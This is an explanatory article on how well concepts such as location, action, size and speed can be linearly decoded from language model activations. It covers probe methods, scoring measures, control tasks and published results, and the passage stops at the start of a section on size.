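# Differences in how well concepts are linearly decodable from language model activations

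## What it means to decode a concept from a model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, then uses them to predict the next word. Researchers can copy these numbers at any stage and try to predict a property of the text from them, such as the latitude of a city it names or the subject of a scientific abstract. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the numbers while the model stays fixed. A property is linearly decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline on examples that weren't used to fit it.

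The same kind of probe, applied to the same model, decodes some properties better than others. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted one type of regression to Pythia-2.8B (an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters) to predict facts about places and historical figures from their names. On R², where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the probe reached 0.79 for a place's longitude, 0.76 for its latitude and 0.70 for the year of a person's death. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran one linear classifier on pairs of scientific topics in eleven models, from 124 million to 24 billion parameters. It separated most pairs completely, and the usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Among everyday concepts,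 probes tend to recover locations and actions better than sizes and speeds.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barenholtz found that Pythia split 97% of the place and person names in his data into more than one token, with a median of three. The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation; GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation.

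Each layer adds its output to a token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, meaning that every number it takes in is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. The layer then processes this input, which can involve nonlinear operations, and adds the result back through another linear map. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so the last token of a three-token name can hold information about the whole name, which is why researchers often probe that token. After the final layer, another linear map, the unembedding, gives each possible next token a score.

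### A linear probe at work

Write *h* for an activation. A linear probe has a weight for each number in *h*, collected in a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. Its prediction is

*w·h + b* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image networks and compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places without affecting it. For a label with several categories, the probe uses a separate set of weights to compute a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. For a number such as latitude, the probe is a linear regression, usually ridge regression, which penalises large weights to reduce overfitting.

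Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and five animal words came out as follows. The figures are invented.

| Word | Activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Size (large = 1) | Size probe: *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1 | Location (water = 1) | Location probe: −*h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 1 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fast |
| seahorse | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | slow |
| ox | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | slow |
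| dolphin | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fast |
| cow (held out) | (3.1, 1.2) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | slow |

Fitting a size probe to the first four words gives *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1. For *ox*, the probe gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is correct. For *cow*, which was not used in the fitting, it gives 0.9, much closer to "large" than to "small". A location probe with different weights works equally well on the same activations.

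No choice of *w* and *b* works for speed, however. The midpoint of the two fast words, *mouse* and *dolphin*, is (2.5, 1), which is also the midpoint of the two slow words, *seahorse* and *ox*. A weighted sum that is high for both fast words must be high at that point, and one that is low for both slow words must be low there, so no weighted sum can do both. The best least-squares fit predicts 0.5 for all four words, which gives an R² of 0.

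The activations still determine speed. All four are different, so a lookup table would get every word right. A formula would too. If *s* is the size reading and *l* is the location reading, then 1 − *s* − *l* + 2*sl* is 1 for the fast words and 0 for the slow ones. But this formula multiplies the two readings together, which a linear probe cannot do.

### Concepts as directions

In the table, going from small to large adds the same vector, (2, 1), whether the animal lives on land or in water, and going from land to water always adds (1, 1). The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that real models store concepts this way. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a direction, which is a fixed vector in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022)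 described and argued for this hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that much interpretability research assumes it without stating it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis a family of hypotheses. One form listed in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) concerns differences (the vector from "women" to "men" roughly equals the vector from "queen" to "king"), and another concerns linear probes that measure a concept's value. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter definition from Park and colleagues, which also requires that intervening along one concept's direction leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged.

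*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws the most important distinction for probing, between linear representation (the activation is a sum of concept vectors) and linear accessibility (a weighted sum of the activation gives the concept back, to within a small error). It also distinguishes a concept's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation, from its probe vector, which reads the concept out. In the animal table, size has the representation vector (2, 1) and the probe vector (1, −1). These point in quite different directions because the size probe has to ignore the vector (1, 1) that location adds, and (1, −1) is perpendicular to it. So a successful probe's weights give the direction for reading a concept, which may differ from the direction in which the model added it.

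In superposition, a model stores more concepts than the activation has numbers by using directions that partly overlap. Because of this overlap, one concept's presence slightly affects the reading for another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small artificial networks that did this. With five features and two dimensions, the network arranged all five as a pentagon once each feature was absent 90% of the time. Superposition depends on that rarity, because concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

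Garg and colleagues calculated how much the crowding limits linear decoding. Suppose there are *m* possible concepts and at most *k* are present in any one text. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*). A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*), which grows almost as fast as the square of *k*. A model could therefore store its concepts as a sum of directions and still have some that no linear probe can decode accurately.

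Static word embeddings, which predate today's language models, also have directions for concepts. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which other words it occurs with, and no network processes the sentence. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A probe on these vectors can therefore recover only what was available from word associations. Some properties are also easier to decode than others from static vectors, at least when the vectors come from people's free associations. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026), one type of ridge regression on such vectors gave R² values from 0.40 to 0.85, depending on which rated property of German words it predicted.

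### Why the readout is linear

A linear probe is a poor choice for extracting as much information as possible, but it is useful because the model's own layers read the residual stream through linear maps. If a weighted sum of the activations can recover a concept, the next layer can pick it out in a single step. The model needs further computation to use a concept encoded in some other format.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture forces concepts into linear form. One experiment removes this constraint by replacing the usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network in a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97. The nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers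 in a regular circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

The theorem applies only to features that a linear map can already recover, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that these features occupy a fixed subspace whatever the context. The proof does not rule out that a concept the model needs only inside a nonlinear layer could take another form.

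When a probe is flexible enough, it is very hard to tell whether the model represented a concept or the probe computed it. The speed formula above, for example, gets every animal right, but it does so by computing speed from size and location. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) uses only linear probes for this reason, fitting ridge regressions for 58 properties of words in ten models of 304 million to 32 billion parameters. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the contrary argument of Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to know how much information the activations hold should use the most complex probe available, since a weaker one can only underestimate it. Both positions are reasonable, but how much information the activations hold is a different question from whether the model represents the concept.

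### Present, accessible, used

It is easy to confuse three claims about a concept. The first is that the information is present in the activations, meaning that some decoder, however complex, could recover it. The second is that the information is linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. The third is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it would change the model's output.

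Activations can contain information about a concept without a linear probe being able to read it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to run. Each layer of a network computes its output from what came before, so the network never gains information about its input as it goes deeper, but the information can become easier to read. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because processing had put the information into a form that a weighted sum could use.

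This makes low scores hard to interpret. In the animal table, speed scores zero even though it is fully present, yet Belinkov notes that researchers commonly take a low score to mean that a property is absent from the activations or unusable.

A probe can score highly on a concept that the model doesn't use. Suppose every later layer depends on the two-number activation only through a weighted sum with weights (−1, 2). Going from small to large adds (2, 1) to the activation, which changes the weighted sum by −2 + 2 = 0, so size has no effect on the output even though the size probe is still perfect. Something similar happens in trained networks. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a linguistic property took the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from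 the resulting model's representations.

### Location, action, size and speed as labels

A probe predicts a label for a concept. For each of the four concepts, including "location" and "size", that label can be a category, a rating by human judges or a physical quantity.

| Concept | Category | Rating | Physical quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | above or below; country | how far a word's meaning is spatial | latitude, longitude |
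| Action | running, cutting, lifting | how readily a word evokes bodily movement | duration of the movement |
| Size | small or large | 0 (very small) to 100 (very large) | length, mass |
| Speed | slow or fast | 0 (very slow) to 100 (very fast) | kilometres per hour |

Published work uses all three columns. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats location as a relation between objects, such as "above", while Barenholtz uses coordinates. The 0-to-100 scales for size and speed come from *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026), which applied them to made-up words.

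Ratings need the most care to interpret because they can measure different kinds of things. In *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* (2025), the "space" rating measures how much a word's meaning relates to location, direction, distance and the like, and the "action" rating measures how easily the word brings bodily actions to mind. A probe that predicts the space rating perfectly can identify "harbour" as a spatial word without being able to locate any harbour. A size rating, however, measures how big the thing is. Ranking "space" above "size" based on such ratings therefore compares how much a word relates to a topic with where a thing falls on a scale.

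Four explanations could account for any remaining difference, and more than one may be right. The labels, examples or scoring may favour some concepts regardless of what the activations contain. The words that appear together in text may distinguish places and actions more clearly than sizes and speeds. The model may learn a cleaner direction for a concept that its training text mentions often or that helps it predict the next word. Or the model may store the poorly decoded concepts weakly, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, as with speed in the animal table.

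## How decodability is measured

To measure how well a concept can be decoded, researchers choose and label texts, record the model's activations on them, fit a probe to some of the examples, and score it on the rest. Choices at each step, including how to calculate the score from the probe's mistakes, can favour one concept over another.

### Texts, labels and activations

Labels usually come from people's ratings, reference works or annotated text. Tikhomirova and Wulff took their 58 word properties from psychNorms, a database that pools dozens of studies in which people rated words or responded to them. The number of words covered ranges from 703 to 79,671 depending on the property, and a property might score well just because its word list is longer or easier. They therefore chose 9,966 words with as much overlap between the properties as possible.

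The researcher then runs each text through the model and records the activations. Most studies fit a separate probe at every layer, because the layer where a concept decodes best varies and is seldom the last. After Tikhomirova and Wulff subtracted the score on shuffled labels, the final layer was not the best for any property in any of their ten models. For words of several tokens, Li and Subramani (2025) kept the last token's activation in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, while Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the activations of all the tokens. Both this choice and the choice of sentence around the word can change the scores.

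### Splitting the data

Decodability has to be measured on held-out examples, because a probe's score on the examples used to fit it is very weak evidence of decodability. The smallest GPT-2 has activations of 768 numbers, so a linear probe can reproduce almost any labels on 769 words exactly, even random ones.

Holding out sentences at random isn't enough either. If "elephant" appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to recognise the word and attach the label "large" to it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe a "probe" with no learned weights that works this way. It returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word didn't occur there. Such a lookup table would get nearly everything right on a property like size, which hardly changes from sentence to sentence.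 The remedy is to split by word, so that no word occurs in both sets. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for word statistics in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, putting 80% of the distinct tokens or token sequences in the training set and the other 20% in the test set.

A split by word still leaves a shortcut. If the word list mixes animals and vehicles, and most of the vehicles are large, a probe can score well on size by detecting vehicles. Splitting by topic (fit on animals, test on vehicles) removes this shortcut. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows how much this can matter, using published datasets of true and false statements. A classifier that saw only the letters and words of each statement, with no language model involved, reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that compare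 two numbers. When Garg trained it on these statements and tested it on statements about Spanish-English translations, it scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes, which read a language model's activations, scored 0.97 on the same transfer.

The researcher also has to choose settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights, without looking at the test examples. Barenholtz used only the training data to compare twenty penalties between 0.01 and 1,000 and to compute directions and rescaling factors. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at random, divided them into five parts, held out each part in turn, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. Layers should also be chosen without the test examples, because the best of 24 layers' test scores can be high partly by chance.

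### Fitting the probe

For categories, the standard choice is logistic regression. With weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ for category *k*, the probability of that category is

*p*(*k*) = exp(*w*ₖ·*h* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*h* + *b*ⱼ)

Fitting means finding the weights that make the correct categories of the training examples as probable as possible. With two categories, such as small and large, the formula reduces to a single direction and a threshold.

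For ratings and physical quantities, ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *w·h*ᵢ − *b*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

where *y*ᵢ is the label of example *i*, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Tikhomirova and Wulff's largest activations had 5,376 numbers, but each fit had only 3,200 training words. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would have matched those labels perfectly. Ridge regression can handle categories as well: Li and Subramani coded each category as a column of zeros and ones, which let them solve for all the weights in one formula even with thousands of categories.

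A simpler method, the difference of class means, skips the optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative examples, and projects new activations onto the result:

*w* = (mean of positives) − (mean of negatives)

Barenholtz used this method for pain and emotion, following the earlier studies he was re-examining. It needs little data, because it estimates only two averages, but it doesn't correct for other concepts. In the invented animal table, the two large animals average (3.5, 1.5) and the two small ones (1.5, 0.5), so the size direction is (2, 1). Projecting onto it gives 2 for *mouse*, 5 for *seahorse*, 7 for *ox* and 10 for *dolphin*, and a threshold of 6, halfway between the class averages, classifies all four correctly. For location, the direction is (1, 1), the projections are 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the threshold is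 3.5. This puts *seahorse* on land and *ox* in the water, so accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, although a fitted linear probe classifies both size and location perfectly. The method fails on location because size shifts the activations further than location does, and partly along the same line.

Projection onto an antonym axis needs no labelled examples. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built a size axis from the static embeddings of six words:

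*a* = mean(large, big, huge) − mean(small, little, tiny)

The projection *h·a* then places any other word on the scale. The formula is a difference of class means with three words in each class. The researchers applied it to GloVe, a set of static embeddings with 300 numbers per word, and compared the projections with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 would mean no relation. Without the subtraction, the median fell to 0.18 for projections onto only the "more" words (large, big, huge) and to 0 for projections onto only the "less" words. The direction of the line also depended on the choice of words. On average, the line between one pair of antonyms was nearly 60 degrees away from the average of the other eight lines for the same property.

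All four methods predict one label per word or text. A linear relational embedding instead maps the subject of a relation, such as France, to its object, Paris.

### Accuracy, R² and AUC

Accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, is the easiest score to understand and the easiest to misread. Take an invented result in which a probe sorts words into four equally common locations with 70% accuracy, and into two equally common sizes with 78% accuracy. Size appears to decode better. But guessing would get 25% of the locations right and 50% of the sizes. The skill score corrects for this:

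skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rescaling probe accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 for location and (0.78 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.56 for size, so location scores higher than size even though its raw accuracy is lower.

If a probe reads the right answer from a share *s* of the examples and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*) × chance, and solving for *s* gives the skill score. A real probe may instead have partial information about every example. Suppose the four locations are north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west, and the activations reveal east or west perfectly but contain no information about north or south. The probe then gets 50% right, for a skill score of 0.33. If the same places are labeled only east or west, the score is 1. Chance correction makes comparisons between concepts with different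 numbers of classes less misleading, but it's better to give both concepts the same number of classes.

Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. If 90% of the words name small things, a probe that always predicts "small" is 90% accurate, so the chance baseline should be the share of words in the most common class.

For labels with two classes, AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare the positives are. Suppose a probe for size gives three large things scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three small things scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of a large and a small thing, only one is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so 2 × AUC − 1 puts the result on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Grand and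 colleagues used a similar measure for ratings, the share of all word pairs that the projection and the human raters put in the same order. Its median was 65%, against 50% for guessing.

For numerical labels the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

Here *ŷ*ᵢ is the probe's prediction and *ȳ* is the average label. On held-out data, R² is negative if the probe does worse than always predicting the average. R² also depends on how much the labels vary. A size probe whose typical error is 10 points on a 100-point scale has an R² of 0.84 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25, as they might for a list running from ants to whales. On a list of farm animals whose ratings have a standard deviation of 12.5, R² is 0.36, even though the typical error is still 10 points.

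No formula converts R² into a skill score, so latitude with an R² of 0.6 and "above or below" with a skill score of 0.6 may not be equally decodable. Correlation is a third measure, and a correlation of 0.47 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.22.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising words. For each real task they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the difference:

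selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the control labels

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, using 45 part-of-speech labels and a control task that assigned each word a random label. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could have got much of its accuracy by memorising which label goes with each word, so its extra 0.1 points on the real labels are weak evidence about ELMo.

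Selectivity can also change which layer appears to encode a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random labels.

Pimentel and colleagues criticised the measure because random labels fixed for each word create a trivial lookup task that doesn't look like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that the control score dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. The score therefore depends on the activations too, although Hewitt and Liang had intended it to measure the probe alone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets low selectivity as a sign that nobody can tell whether the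 probe relied on the property or on something spurious.

In Wang and colleagues' results on the Pythia models, selectivity was negative throughout training for dependency depth (the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of its sentence). Depth varies with the sentence, but the control labels depend only on the word, which is easier to decode from the activations. The score for depth still rose steadily during training, so negative selectivity didn't mean that the concept was missing.

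Splitting the data by token sequence had the opposite effect. A control probe can't predict random labels for sequences it has never seen, so its R² was negative, and subtracting it raised selectivity above the R² on the real labels. Tikhomirova and Wulff got the same effect when they shuffled their labels, which gave R² values from −0.58 to −0.01. At the bottom of that range, a property with an R² of 0.30 would have a selectivity of 0.88. Selectivity and R² are therefore not interchangeable, even though both come from the same regression.

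Selectivity is popular but of limited use for comparing concepts. The control labels are random, so the expected control score depends on the words, the mix of labels, the activations and the probe, but not on the concept. If size and location use the same words and the same mix of labels, selectivity subtracts the same amount from both scores and doesn't change their order. It's more useful for comparing probes, layers or models.

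### What the text already gives away

A concept can also score well because the wording reveals it. Garg proposes measuring every probe against a floor, the score that some simpler description of the input achieves, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The skill score is the special case where the floor is guessing and the ceiling is 1.

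The choice of floor can greatly change a result. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. The probe reached about 93% accuracy. Always giving the more common answer gets 66.9%, and with that floor the skill score is 0.79. A lookup based on only the last word before the verb gets 84.7%, and with that floor the skill score falls to 0.54.

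Garg also computed floors for published probes that predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Counts of short letter sequences in the names, with no language model, gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63 to 77% of the gap between these floors and a perfect score, so the models contain information about location beyond what the spelling of names provides. Within New York City, the letter counts alone gave 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 on the 70-billion-parameter one, which is no evidence that the models represent where places are within the city.

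Ceilings matter when the input doesn't contain enough information. Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to combine the results of several noisy studies, and probed for a quantity the models need to weight the studies. When he changed the data so that the studies were less informative, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best achievable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² didn't indicate a worse representation. Similarly, nobody could tell an animal's size from a sentence that doesn't identify the animal. With ordinary text, though, researchers can rarely calculate the ceiling. Garg sets it to 1 for the language models, which can only understate the share that a probe recovers.

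### The linear-nonlinear gap

To check whether activations hold a concept in a form that a weighted sum can't read, researchers fit a small neural network to the same activations and labels and compare:

gap = nonlinear score − linear score

In the animal table, speed has a gap of 1 in R². Li and Subramani measured the gap in accuracy across 25 models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters. For a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, linear probes scored 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer in most of the languages tested, and networks with 64 hidden units barely improved on them. For the word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*), linear accuracy fell in later layers, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. The networks' accuracy fell much less, so the later layers still encoded much of the information about the dictionary form, but less linearly.

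*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports a minimal gap between linear probes and networks with 256 hidden units for the places and dates it studied. The paper takes this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that both are linearly decodable. The weaker claim is safer, because a small gap shows only that the network decoded little that the linear probe did not, and a network with too little data or poorly chosen settings may also fail to decode information that is present. Li and Subramani say that the gap typically ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. A negative gap, where the linear probe does better, means that the network was badly fitted, because a well-fitted one can imitate a linear probe.

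A large gap between the probing network's accuracy and the linear probe's can also mislead, if the network computed the concept itself. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case in ELMo. Their network often labelled the first word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." correctly but called "Systems" a plural proper noun, when the annotators had marked it as singular. They suspect that the network detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them. The linear probe made this error much less often. A gap is therefore more convincing if the network is also selective. Limiting the network to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

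### Directions learned without labels

Every method so far starts from a concept that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, usually many more than the activation has numbers, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the strengths *f* at zero. Wang and colleagues note that no known concept guides the training. The researcher uses labels only afterwards, to find a dictionary entry that is active on, say, large things and to compute its AUC on held-out words.

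An entry that closely matches size is interesting because the dictionary was not trained to find size. As with the choice of layer, the researcher has to pick the entry on one set of words and score it on another, because some of the tens of thousands of entries will match almost any short word list by accident. A poor match is hard to interpret, because size may be split across several entries (one for large animals, another for large buildings) that a linear probe could add together.

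### What a low score can mean

With any of these methods, a low score may mean that the activations contain no information about the concept, but it can also have other causes, which differ somewhat between methods.

| Method | Present but weak | Present but nonlinear | Badly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | too few examples to find the direction | no flat boundary separates the classes | wrong categories, or cut-offs in arbitrary places |
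| Ridge regression | the penalty shrinks a faint signal away | the label follows a curve or a combination of concepts | noisy ratings, or labels that barely vary |
| Difference of class means | a stronger concept overlaps with it | both classes have the same average | errors pull the two averages together |
| Antonym axis | other differences between the antonyms dominate | the scale bends between its ends | the antonyms have other senses ("a big mistake") |
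| Small neural network | too few examples for so many weights | the form is too complex for the network | the same faults as for a linear probe |
| Sparse autoencoder entry | too faint or rare to earn an entry | no single direction carries it | the label combines several entries, or part of one |

Further tests can narrow down the causes of a low score. If the score keeps rising as the researcher adds training examples, the signal was probably weak or the data too scarce. A much higher score from a neural network probe than from a linear one suggests that the concept is encoded nonlinearly. If the human raters disagree, even a probe that reads the concept perfectly would score poorly. The concept's absence is the hardest to establish, because some untried decoder might always succeed. The best evidence for it is that linear and nonlinear probes both score no better than the baseline, even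 with plenty of data and reliable labels.

### Comparing two concepts fairly

The cleanest way to compare two concepts is to label the same words for both, with the same number of classes in the same proportions, and fit the same kind of probe to the same model's activations. Each probe should use the layer where it works best, chosen without the test words. Researchers can compare size and speed this way because people can rate one list of animals for both. Location often needs different examples, such as cities or objects in a scene. Each concept then needs its own baseline score, and it is better to compare how much of the gap between baseline and a perfect score each probe closes than to compare raw scores.

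The concepts being compared also need the same amount of probe training data. When Wang and colleagues cut the data for their part-of-speech probes on Pythia-410M to 1/64 of its original size, typical accuracy on the same model fell from 0.82 to 0.72, with 16 possible labels. A concept with a shorter word list can therefore score that much lower even if the model represents it equally well.

Finally, the difference between two concepts' scores has to be larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test words. In the invented example, location had a skill score of 0.60 and size 0.56. If each score came from 100 independent held-out words, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.12 for location, 0.16 for size and 0.20 for the difference between them. The lead of 0.04 would be well within that margin, and distinguishing it from zero would take about 2,500 held-out words per concept.

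## Which concepts decode well and which decode poorly

No known study ranks location, action, size and speed within one small model. The usual ordering, with location and action above size and speed, comes from separate tests that used different models, labels and scores. Location decodes well fairly consistently across these tests. Action's high rank is doubtful because it came last in the only small-model test that compared it directly with a location-like property. The size scores come from models with 6 billion parameters or more, and none of the tests below covers speed.

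### Six ratings of the same words

*Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations* comes closest to a direct ranking. It uses ratings of 17,940 Chinese words for vision, action, social meaning, emotion, time and space. Thirty people rated each word on all six scales, from 1 to 7. Using the same words for all six properties rules out a common cause of misleading comparisons.

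The researchers ran each word through a model in up to 1,000 newspaper sentences, averaged its final-layer activations, and compressed the averages while keeping at least 80% of their variance. Write *v* for the resulting vector. The method then learns a matrix *W* and computes

*x* = *vW*, with *W*ᵀ*W* ≈ *I*

The condition on *W* makes it close to a rotation, so the similarities between words hardly change. Training also pushes the information about each rating into its own group of coordinates in *x*, and a ridge regression then predicts the rating from that group alone. This counts as a linear readout because *W* is linear, which makes the prediction a weighted sum of the numbers in *v*. But training *W* also uses the ratings, so the scores may be higher than an ordinary ridge probe would get.

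For a Chinese LLaMA2 with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.88 for vision, 0.87 for space, 0.85 for social meaning, 0.81 for time, 0.77 for emotion and 0.75 for action. Guessing would give about 0. These correlations imply an R² of at most 0.76 for space and 0.56 for action.

Action decoded worst in all six transformers tested, and a larger model barely improved its score. LLaMA2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.755 on action, compared with 0.750 for the small model. The small model's action coordinates were also the least specific, predicting the other five ratings with an average correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.17 for the space coordinates and 0.06 for the social ones. The action coordinates were more specific in the 7-billion-parameter model, where their average correlation with the other ratings was 0.17.

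The study also tested two sets of static embeddings. On Word2Vec, space scored 0.79 and action 0.70, so the gap between them existed without any processing of context. Action still scored higher than emotion and time (both 0.65) there. It fell behind them in the transformers because their scores rose much more. From Word2Vec to the small LLaMA2, time rose by 0.16, emotion by 0.12 and action by 0.05.

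A correlation of 0.75 is still high, and the test doesn't show that models represent actions badly. The ratings measure only how strongly a word relates to action or space, so a probe can score well on space by separating words about places from words like "justice", which got 1.1 out of 7 for space.

### Kinds of things and their attributes in GPT-2

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, tested a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on properties that people listed for 638 concepts. For an apple, these might include being round and growing on trees. The properties fall into five classes: taxonomic (is a fruit), functional (is used for cutting), visual (is green), other perceptual (is loud) and encyclopedic (has vitamins).

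The researchers collected up to 500 sentences for each word, averaged the word's activations at each layer, and fitted a separate logistic regression for each property. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

At GPT-2's best layer for each class of property, F1 averaged 0.63 for taxonomic properties, 0.44 for non-visual perceptual ones, 0.43 for functional ones, 0.42 for visual ones and 0.38 for encyclopedic ones. It is therefore much easier to decode from GPT-2's activations what kind of thing a word names than what the thing looks like or what people do with it.

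Part of this gap may come from using F1 as the score. A probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.27 on a property that is true of 100 of the 638 concepts, but only 0.016 on one that is true of five. If taxonomic properties apply to more concepts on average, they have a higher baseline, and the published averages don't correct for this. The averages also don't give separate scores for individual properties, such as being large or being fast.

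However, taxonomic properties decoded best under several conditions. Derby and colleagues also probed the activation just before each word, when GPT-2 had read only the preceding context. Taxonomic properties scored 0.52, and the other four classes scored 0.31 to 0.38. The pattern was the same in an older recurrent network after it had read the word, with 0.63 for taxonomic properties and 0.34 to 0.40 for the rest. After reading the word, GPT-2 matched this network on taxonomic properties and did slightly better on all the others, so its gap was a little smaller. Derby and colleagues suggest that the transformer's heavier use of context may explain this.

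Functional properties, the class closest to action, score 0.43, and visual properties, where size would most naturally belong, score practically the same at 0.42. If actions were generally easier to decode than appearance in small models, there should be a larger gap between these scores.

### Size

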